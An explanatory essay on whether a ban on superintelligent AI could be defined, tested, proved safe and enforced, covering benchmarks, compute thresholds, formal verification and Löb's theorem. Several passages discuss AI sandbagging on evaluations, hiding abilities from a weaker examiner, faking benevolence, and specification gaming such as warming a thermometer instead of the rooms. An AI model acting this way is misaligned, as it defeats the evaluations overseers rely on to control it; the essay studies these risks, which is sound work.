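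The score also depends on the choice of programming language or, strictly, on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That change is negligible for many purposes, but it matters here because K is an exponent. A 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million, which is easily enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Hutter himself later accepted this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which called the measure "entirely subjective".

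Giving simple environments the most weight is a particular problem for a ban. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on performance in those at or below 100 bits. A superintelligence would presumably differ most from a merely clever system in complicated settings, such as planning a military campaign, and these settings barely affect the score.

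Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reply that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Legg and Hutter are right that some environments have to count more than others, because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many of them, but this shows only that somebody has to choose the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) observes that adding up the results also assumes that performance in very different environments can be measured on a single scale.

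### Better at some things, worse at others

The difficulty doesn't depend on infinite sums. It arises with two systems and three tasks, as in this invented example with scores out of 100:

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 95 | 60 |
| Writing software | 80 | 70 |
| Controlling a robot | 20 | 70 |

If the tasks count equally, B averages 67 and A 65, so B is smarter. If theorems count double, A wins by 72.5 to 65. A system that scored 97, 85 and 30 would beat A under any weighting, but its ranking against B would depend on the weights. This is a partial order, which means that some pairs have no definite ranking. Decision theory has the same structure, as Dominitz and Manski explain. Nearly everyone agrees that we should reject an option if another is at least as good in every situation and better in some, but there is no uniquely best way to choose among the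 options that remain.

Suppose B is the enforcer and a company wants to build A. If "smarter" means at least as good at everything and better at something, A is legal, and the company can keep any system legal by leaving it worse than B at one task. If "smarter" means better at anything at all, the rule prohibits pocket calculators. "Smarter at nearly all cognitive tasks" falls between the two, but it requires a list of tasks and a decision about how many exceptions to allow. A developer who knew the list could also make a system fail enough of the tasks to stay legal.

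In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) sets stricter conditions for a fair comparison: the two systems must be able to learn the same range of tasks and must start with similar built-in knowledge. He also argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so comparing the highest skill each system has reached does not compare their intelligence. This distinction is reasonable for science, but a ban can't rely on it, because an AI that needed an enormous amount of practice to learn to break into banks is just as dangerous as one that learned quickly.

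The leading models of late 2026 are an example of partial order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers software development among other work, ASCII.jp reported in *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that it handled a toy piano and an abacus easily, and that all nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without moving the packages, but none got any laundry into a washing machine.

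The models' order changes even within robotics, though a definition of superintelligence could perhaps ignore tasks like gripping a sock because they are not cognitive. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 71.0 to 57.5 in the humanoid test, which gave partial credit. Results from another test, Robots' Last Exam, came out three days later and covered 16 complete jobs of several steps each, such as preparing a drink. With a pair of free-floating grippers in place of a robot's body, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra finished one, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. With a simulated body, none of the nine models finished any.

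The choice of tasks can decide the winner. GPT-6 Astra briefly led a robotics benchmark of 42 tasks called RoboDojo, although specialised robot models were better at precise movements such as putting tubes into a rack. It led because enough of the tasks, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, needed general knowledge. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* concludes that just a couple more tasks it was weak at might have put another model on top.

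The same thing happens with skills that are harder to score. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rates GPT-6.2 Astra very high on intelligence and very low on wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. He also notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's general index only at its highest effort setting, and ties with its rivals one setting lower. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on how long each is allowed to think.

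### Why a failed test proves so little

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests set a lower bound on ability but never an upper one. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been asked in the wrong way. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. After another team built better software around it, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% with several.

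Barnett and Thiergart worked at MIRI, which wants a ban, but companies and independent testers have since found the same effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI reported in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official testing software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, later reported an even wider range for a single model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's scores run from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the software around it and its effort setting.

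ARC Prize defends its plainer setup as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and it probably is, but an enforcer needs to know the most that a model can do under any setup. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains why finding this out is laborious. A person may have to step in when a model gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a website's check that its visitor is human, and nobody can do this across hundreds of tasks. Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability, because a task precise enough to score is also precise enough to train on. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found in 2024 that on some tasks the testing method changed the results much more than the model version did.

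Tests measure a model's ability only if the model is trying. A model might deliberately do badly to seem harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can sometimes counter this by training the model on examples of success, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no such examples for abilities beyond any human's.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues mathematically that an examiner's own abilities limit how well it can test for a ceiling on a candidate's. Suppose a wine taster examines other tasters. A candidate who can't distinguish two wines that the examiner can will eventually give the same answer for both and fail. But a candidate with a finer palate who knows which wines the examiner confuses can hide the extra ability by giving those wines the same answer. Passing therefore shows that a candidate is at least as discerning as the examiner, but not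 how much more discerning.

The theorem concerns the ability to tell things apart, which Mahran treats as necessary but not sufficient for competence. It also assumes that the candidate knows how the examiner perceives. It still applies closely to the prohibition, because an enforcer checking whether a system is smarter than itself is looking for the kind of ability it is worst placed to detect. This is another reason to set the limit well below the enforcer's own level. However, Mahran also shows that no test of behaviour can catch a perfect imitation of a weaker model. Several examiners with different strengths can do better than any one of them.

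If skilled testers spend months trying to get a model to do something and never succeed, that is some evidence that it can't, and a regulator could add a safety margin. But it is hard to know how large the margin should be, since better software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task.

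A more basic obstacle is that the prohibition forbids creating certain models, and nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers try to solve this by testing for "precursor" abilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous abilities may appear at the same time as the precursors, or so soon afterward that no test is run in between.

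### A thousand permitted copies

A model that really is below the limit might exceed it with help. Suppose that a permitted model has a 5% chance of finding a way into a bank's computers. If a hundred copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%.

This works because success is easy to recognise. It works less well for tasks where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as choosing a long-term strategy. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so their attempts are not fully independent, and running a million copies doesn't help if the model has no chance of succeeding. A group can divide up a large job, but it has to coordinate, and a thousand average mathematicians may not be able to do what one great mathematician can.

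Speed and tools also add to what a system can do. In one ARC Prize experiment, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code and wrote new tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted patrols' movements. ARC Prize therefore treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. An inspector who had approved the model alone would have missed part of what it could do. Anthropic similarly found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the job.

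It is unclear whether the limit should apply to each copy of a system or to a group of copies working together. Aguirre (2025) warns in *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent systems could form groups far larger and more effective than groups of people, and could supplant whole companies and nations. If the limit applies to each copy separately, ten thousand permitted copies working as one organisation remain legal however capable the organisation is. If it applies to the group, the law has to define a group, perhaps as the copies that share a goal or the copies that one owner runs. The law also has to specify whether AI is compared with the best individual person or with all of humanity working together with its computers. Beating the best person at nearly everything is much easier, so a ban only on systems that could beat all of humanity would permit far more.

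### Counting operations instead

Legislators can avoid many of these problems by regulating something that they can count. The usual choice is training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, propose limits on new training:

| New training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
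| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Post-training is further training of a model after its main run, for example to improve its reasoning. It needs its own limit because a developer could take an existing powerful model and add new abilities in a run far smaller than the original. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty.

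The ban on new training thus starts well below the scale companies have already reached. Scher and colleagues mention two models slightly above the line, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Nobody thinks either is a superintelligence. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks, which is stricter than the usual "all or nearly all", but Scher and colleagues want to stop progress earlier, before AI can automate AI research. They also say nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they set the limit low because they think setting it too high could be catastrophic.

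The treaty also requires owners to put any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16 would need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years at full speed, to reach the banned level. It could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so an unmonitored cluster could still carry out a run that legally required approval.

Compute has two large advantages over tests. A regulator can estimate it before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time. And sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, doesn't change how many operations went into training.

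But compute only roughly indicates ability. DeepSeek-R1 is much better at mathematics than the original GPT-4, although its training took less than half as much compute. As methods and data improve, developers can train more capable systems while staying below any fixed threshold. A training threshold also doesn't cover what happens after training, when users give a model tools or run thousands of copies of it. Aguirre proposes hard caps on the compute for running AI as well as for training it, which would at least limit how fast systems run and how many copies run at once. A threshold can also catch harmless systems, since a large training run might produce a model with only a narrow medical use. The MIRI treaty therefore allows its technical body to authorise some specialised runs.

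The same body would test new models and adjust the thresholds. Lower bounds are useful for this, because if a model trained with 10^23 FLOP turns out to be dangerous, the limit should come down. If no such model does anything alarming, the limit may be low enough, or the testers may have missed something. In an emergency, the treaty would let the body's director change the key thresholds for up to thirty days without approval from the executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China.

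### Human level or the enforcer's level

A threshold of 10^24 FLOP is the same whoever enforces it. A ceiling at human level is also fixed in principle, since human abilities change slowly, but Aguirre objects that "human-level" leaves open which humans and which abilities. People already disagree about whether AI has reached human level. Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that when GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that model. ARC Prize called Astra the best model it had tested but declined to call it AGI. Under a human-level ceiling, a court would have to settle such disputes with a company's business at stake.

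If the law bans any AI smarter than its enforcer, the limit rises whenever the enforcer improves. Suppose for simplicity that everyone accepts a single scale of intelligence, on which the best humans score 50 and an AI enforcer scores 100. The law then prohibits an unproven system that would score 120. If the enforcer improves itself to 150, that system becomes legal. This makes sense from the enforcer's point of view, because it can now control the system. But the system is still as far beyond humans as it was before, and they are safe from it only while the enforcer stays both stronger than the system and friendly to humans.

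When governments enforce the ban, the two ceilings start in about the same place, because the enforcers are human. The ceilings diverge once inspectors use AI themselves. If "smarter than the enforcer" means smarter than officials with the best legal tools, each better tool raises the ceiling, which makes a still better tool legal. The ceiling could then rise well past human ability in small legal steps, without anyone having to prove that a system is friendly. Comparing AI with unaided humans would prevent this, but a government that obeyed the same ceiling would have to police the ban with AI no better than the AI it allows everyone else.

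## Could a smarter system be proved friendly?

Wherever the ceiling lies, a builder may go above it by proving that the new system is friendly. Such a proof needs a formal statement of what "friendly" means, a model of the world in which the system will act, and a derivation showing that the program meets the statement in that world. With F for the statement, W for the model of the world and P for the program, the builder has to show that

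W and P together imply F.

Mathematics can settle only the derivation. People have to judge whether F captures what they want and whether W describes the real world.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a MIRI research agenda, compares the problem to chess. Justifying confidence in a chess program requires a definition of checkmate and the idea of a tree of possible moves. Edgar Allan Poe, who lacked the idea of the tree, argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. Claude Shannon described the idealised solution in 1950. Soares and Fallenstein thought in 2014 that no one had yet described an equivalent solution for general intelligence.

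### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose that a program runs the heating in a care home. Its builder defines F as "the thermometer in the hall never reads below 18°C". On a winter night the program has three options:

| Action | Energy used | Hall thermometer | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 12°C | 12°C |
| Shine a lamp on the thermometer | 1 | 20°C | 12°C |
| Run the boiler | 10 | 20°C | 20°C |

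The program discards every action that would leave the thermometer below 18°C and picks the cheapest of the rest. A two-line proof shows that the thermometer never reads below 18°C, because at least one action passes the test and the program chooses only among actions that pass. The proof is correct, but the program chooses the lamp, which warms the thermometer while the residents sleep at 12°C.

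The builder can change F to "every bedroom is at least 18°C". The program now runs the boiler, and the new proof is correct too. But if the flue is blocked, the boiler fills the bedrooms with carbon monoxide, which neither F nor W covers.

Soares and Fallenstein expect a capable AI that is scored on its observations to seize control of whatever it observes, which is something like shining the lamp. They also describe a real case of an incomplete model. In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported on a search program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts of the circuit that seemed relevant would have left out those computers, so a proof based on it would have missed this solution.

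Writing F is difficult even for a simple physical goal. Soares and Fallenstein imagine scoring an AI by how much diamond it makes, with diamond defined as a particular arrangement of atoms. The AI's model of the world may contain nothing labelled "atom", and its concept of an atom may change if it later learns better physics. Soares and Fallenstein call the problem of connecting the definition to the model "ontology identification". "Flourishing humans" is far harder to connect than diamond. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, add that a system that maximises one good value and neglects the others tends to produce a disaster.

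Another difficulty is that an AI's model of the world must leave things out. As Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an AI is part of the world it reasons about, so its model has to fit inside that world and also cover the AI itself. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) records a further doubt from Goertzel, that a proof based on today's physics may fail when physicists revise their theories.

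### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics think the derivation is also impossible, because of a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. The theorem applies to properties of a program's behaviour, not to properties of its code such as length. If some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for all programs which ones have it. Friendliness is a property of behaviour, so no procedure can correctly sort all programs into friendly and unfriendly.

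*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) directly proves that no general method can tell whether a program will harm humans. The proof starts from Turing's result that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop.

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm could always tell whether running a given program would hurt people.
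2. Take any program T that runs in isolation and so can't hurt anyone. Write a new program that runs T and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program hurts people if T stops, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. No procedure can reveal that for every T, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They also infer from Rice's theorem that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

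The theorem is correct, but the prohibition doesn't need a procedure like Harm. A crude inspector could reject every program that contains the harmful instruction. This inspector would never approve a harmful program, but would reject some harmless ones, in which T runs forever and the program never reaches the instruction. Logicians would call the inspection sound but incomplete. Incompleteness is acceptable under the prohibition because the burden of proof is on the applicant. A system without a proof stays illegal even if it is friendly.

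The enforcer needs only a proof checker, so it doesn't have to be as clever as the applicant. A formal proof is a finite list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a fairly simple program can check them all. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. This is a great advantage over testing, where a clever candidate can hide abilities from a weaker examiner.

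Individual cases can be solvable even when the general problem isn't. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No procedure can recognise them all. In 2016 nobody knew whether a certain five-state machine, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the champion of its class, because nobody had managed to analyse about 40 other machines. In 2024 an online collaboration ruled out all the rivals and confirmed the champion in a machine-checked proof.

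Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but a designer can combine a finite set of operations proven to be aligned into infinitely many provably aligned AIs. Safety would then come from the design, so nobody would have to check for it in the finished system.

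Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply, saying that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. People do verify particular programs written in general-purpose languages, so the language isn't a serious obstacle. Their point about the input is stronger, because a proof covering everything that might happen in the world needs a model of the world.

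Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no method of certifying a general AI can be infallible, complete and fast enough to use. Restricting the AI to a finite computer doesn't help much, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with almost 2,500 digits, which is too many to check. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an examiner might verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system will still be safe after its next modification. On this view, only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can stay certified, and such a system is no longer general.

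That last step goes too far. A system could refuse every modification that lacked a proof, and so keep its certificate while still improving in the ways it could prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita rightly treats such arrangements as a sacrifice of generality, and the prohibition is meant to impose that sacrifice.

None of this shows that a useful superintelligence with a proof exists. Shane Legg's doctoral thesis proved that very powerful prediction programs must be complex and cannot be discovered through mathematical analysis. The blogger at Nintil cited this result and suspected that something similar holds for friendliness. A reader replied that a proof could assume the system is powerful and show only that it would then be safe. Legg had once sketched a proof that friendliness is unprovable, but it didn't hold up. The blogger later became more optimistic.

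### Why an AI can't simply trust its successor

A Sysop that improves itself has to approve systems smarter than itself. It can't do so by predicting everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The Sysop has to reason more abstractly, for example by showing that the successor will never act without first proving the action safe.

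This runs into a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Let T be a consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "the statement φ has a proof in T". According to Löb's theorem,

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. The argument is short:

1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Construct a statement L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then φ". (Gödel showed how to build statements that refer to themselves.)
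3. If L had a proof, T could also prove that L had one, and the two together would give φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. Combining this with the assumption gives □L → φ.
5. But that is just L. T has therefore proved L, and so it also proves □L.
6. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

Suppose an AI, A, acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It aims to build a smarter AI, B, that follows the same rule with the same T.

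1. By reading B's program, A can prove that if B takes an action *b*, then □Safe(*b*).
2. To approve B, A needs to prove that if B takes an action *b*, then Safe(*b*).
3. Getting from one to the other requires □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T can already prove safe. A would have to go through B's possible actions one at a time, which the Vingean principle rules out.

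Adding the missing step to T for every statement would make T inconsistent. The step would then hold for "0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem T would prove that 0 = 1, and from that it could prove anything, including that any action is safe. The system therefore can't adopt the natural argument "my reasoning is sound, and my successor reasons as I do, so its reasoning is sound" as a general rule.

A can avoid this by using a stronger system than B. If T₁ is T plus the assumption that T's proofs are reliable, an AI that uses T₁ can approve one that uses T. But each generation then has a weaker logic than its parent, so an AI that starts a thousand levels above T can approve only a thousand generations.

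Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for designs that "tile", meaning that each AI can approve a successor like itself. One of their constructions uses a logic that contains an unspecified number *k*. If a successor B proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, its predecessor A may conclude that the action is safe for *k* − 1 steps, provided that *k* is above zero. Mathematicians working outside the logic can see that *k* may be as large as they like, so the trust need not run out. But it is unclear what an AI using such a logic would take *k* to mean.

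Some designs that avoid the problem posed by Löb's theorem run into a procrastination problem. An AI that must eventually press a button may instead build a successor that it trusts to press it. If every successor does the same, the button is never pressed. According to *Vingean Reflection*, an online survey of open problems, several constructions avoid both problems, but researchers still find them unsatisfying and have trouble saying exactly why.

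MIRI's *New report* (2015) on this research concedes that real AIs are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but presents proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a smarter mind. Soares and Fallenstein had already reported that many of the same obstacles also arise in early probabilistic logics. But *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

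The simplest result from Demski and colleagues concerns an AI that chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once. Suppose a plan's outcome depends only on how the AI behaves, not on how it thinks. Then for any plan that involves self-modification, an equally good plan produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the AI never has a positive reason to modify itself. But no AI could choose its responses to every possible situation in one calculation, and one that did would not be trusting a smarter successor. Demski and colleagues also treat an AI that decides one action at a time, but their first theorem for it requires what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the AI believes its own decisions are good. They present these results as sketches. The results also concern stability, so a badly designed AI would keep its bad goals just as reliably.

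The prohibition can avoid much of this trouble if an outside examiner approves every successor. Suppose all applicants' systems reason in T and the examiner reasons in the stronger T₁. The examiner can then approve B, and later B's successor, without any loss of logical strength, because it never has to approve an AI that reasons in T₁. This requires that no applicant adopt a logic as strong as the examiner's. Löb's theorem then matters mainly when the examiner replaces itself, which a self-improving Sysop would do constantly but a committee of human mathematicians would not.

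### Is a proof worth the trouble?

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an essay about the Singularity Institute that Sotala co-wrote, argues that a proof of an AI's safety may contain a mistake. Even if it doesn't, the programmers would make compromises and errors in building the AI, so the machine they switched on would not be the one in the proof. The essay compares a 10% chance of complete safety with a 40% chance of a method that is 40% safe, which is better because it works out at 16%. Yampolskiy and Fox want every generation of a self-improving AI to produce a checkable proof that it and its upgrades are safe, but they acknowledge that a single bug, or a short circuit that altered one component, could void the guarantee.

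Yudkowsky replied to the essay that the 40% is an illusion for a system that rewrites itself. Suppose that each modification has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals. Over a billion modifications, the chance that the goals survive is

(1 − 10^−6)^(10^9) ≈ e^−1000,

which is effectively zero. To keep the total risk below 1%, the risk for each modification would have to be below about one in a hundred billion, and no amount of ordinary testing could show that. Yudkowsky didn't expect perfect safety from proofs. He wanted them because a computer chip is orderly enough that a proof might remove the separate risk from each step.

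The argument is good if the AI makes a billion unsupervised changes and the risks are independent. It is much weaker for a system that people replace once a year. It also covers only whether the AI keeps its goals, and if those goals are wrong, a proof that it will keep them forever makes things worse.

### Guaranteed safety for trained systems

Nobody can read the goals of today's leading models from their numbers, a problem the early writers didn't expect. It is therefore unclear what a proof about such a model would refer to. Tegmark and Omohundro propose proofs about the model's actions instead. An inscrutable AI could recommend an action only if it also supplied a proof that the action is safe, and a simple checker would block everything else. They call provably safe systems the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They expect help from automated theorem proving and from mechanistic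 interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained model produces its answers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) generalises the approach. Its components are a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which correspond to W, F and the checking of the derivation. But it requires a *quantitative* guarantee, which need not be absolute. The world model may be a range of models with different probabilities. It need not be complete, and the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the AI will work. Where feasible, it should be cautious and allow for more possible effects than will really occur. In the care home, a cautious model would treat every boiler as one that might leak.

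A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the model. Suppose that a verifier shows that the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million if the model is right, and that there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. If a wrong model leads to catastrophe half the time, the total risk is about

0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5%,

and nearly all of it comes from the part that the proof doesn't cover. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would change almost nothing.

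Engineers could try to learn better models from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn models that can be formally analyzed, and cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error a simplified model introduces. But a model that predicts well isn't necessarily safe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, explains that errors can enter at any stage from the first observation to the final action, lead to unsafe decisions, and persist when the system updates itself. An AI that searches for unusual plans is also likely to reach situations where no one has checked the model's predictions.

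The main dispute is over how much of the world can be modelled this well. Tegmark and Omohundro write that the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". This is believable for a chip or a lock, but very hard to believe for an election or the effect of a persuasive message on a lonely person. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar distinction, writing that verification could ensure that a clever drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that verifying an AI general running a whole war would be an entirely different problem.

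The programme therefore looks strongest where a narrow specification is enough. A checker might prevent an AI from running code that could corrupt a power station's controls, without anyone having to define human flourishing. That would be valuable, but lifting the prohibition requires a proof that covers everything the AI is allowed to do, and an AI confined to actions that a narrow specification can cover could not do much of what people want a superintelligence for.

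### What changed in 2026

Critics used to raise the simpler objection that formal proofs took far too long to write. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in the libraries first.

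On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months, but nobody needed to read it all, because the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* used separate checks to confirm both this proof and a later version of only 76,000 lines.

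These results largely resolve the worry that an enforcer couldn't judge a proof too long or too clever for any human to follow. They also weaken Sotala's objection that the proof may be wrong, at least when the mistake is in the reasoning. The checker could still have a bug, and a very capable applicant might look for one, but an enforcer can run several independently written checkers.

They help much less with F and W. Mathematicians settled what the Riemann hypothesis means long ago, and it requires no model of the physical world. The software proofs concern real products, but they establish only narrow properties. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Such a program could still calculate the wrong answer or send a password to a stranger.

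For ordinary software, the bottleneck seems to have moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. Friendliness has never had a formal statement that could be proved, and faster provers have made that gap more obvious. They haven't removed the other difficulty either, since none of these proofs is about the behaviour of a large trained model. A machine can prove a claim only if it is true and follows from the assumptions, and a trained model may not have the property its builder wants to prove.

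Better provers could even make a bad statement more dangerous. If an applicant's AI searches millions of designs for one that provably satisfies F, it will tend to find the design whose proof is easiest, and this may be the equivalent of the lamp. Asking the AI to write F as well would not solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein warn against delegating a crucial task before understanding exactly what it is, and against giving safety problems to a system that has reasons to deceive its programmers. An AI could usefully search for loopholes in a statement people had written, but people would still have to decide whether to accept the result.

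### Settling for less than proof

Most current proposals don't require a proof. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, for example, asks for scientific consensus and public support. Scher and colleagues don't settle the details of when their treaty would allow superintelligence, but they suggest the conditions might include an alignment field with "a years-long track record" of solving problems and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also mention strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it.

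A track record is evidence only about cases like those already tested. If a method has worked *n* times without a failure, and the cases are alike and independent, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A thousand successes therefore show a failure rate below roughly 0.3%, and it would take about three million to show a rate below one in a million. Engineers accept this sort of evidence for laptops and bridges, where they can add a safety margin and learn from failures. But every success would come from a system below the ceiling, and the first superintelligence would differ from all of those systems in intelligence, which matters most here. An AI that was faking benevolence would also have the same clean record as a benevolent one.

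A longer record would still help by showing whether researchers can predict how a method will behave in the next, more capable system. A field that kept getting those predictions right would deserve more trust than one that had only avoided accidents. For Soares and Fallenstein, however, even extensive testing and an intuition that the system will keep working are not enough unless someone can also explain precisely why it should work.

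Relying on expert consensus instead of proof means giving up the independent check. Anybody with a computer can verify a formal proof, including a hostile government or a sceptical amateur, and the result doesn't depend on the applicant's reputation. With consensus, somebody has to choose the experts and decide how many dissenters are too many. Many of the people who know most about the systems work for the companies that want to build them. Experts can also all be wrong for the same reason, especially if they learned the subject from the same few papers. But they can take account of things that nobody has managed to put into a formal model, such as the carbon monoxide.

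A quantitative guarantee falls between a proof and these standards. Its derivation can be checked, but it doesn't provide certainty about the world. The applicant must also write down the assumptions, so critics know what to challenge. An enforcer could combine this guarantee with the others by requiring proofs for the software that contains and monitors the AI, a record of successful predictions from weaker systems, and broad expert agreement on the remaining assumptions. Even the strict rule needs such agreement on one point, since a proof that a system satisfies F is useful only if people have good reason to believe that F means friendly.

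## How would governments enforce a ban?

Enforcing a ban means stopping developers who go ahead without meeting the conditions for lifting it. In May 2003, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew how to do this. On a mailing list, he challenged advocates of AI regulation to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable," that would make a safe outcome more likely if the government tried to enforce it. He said that none of them had yet managed to do so.

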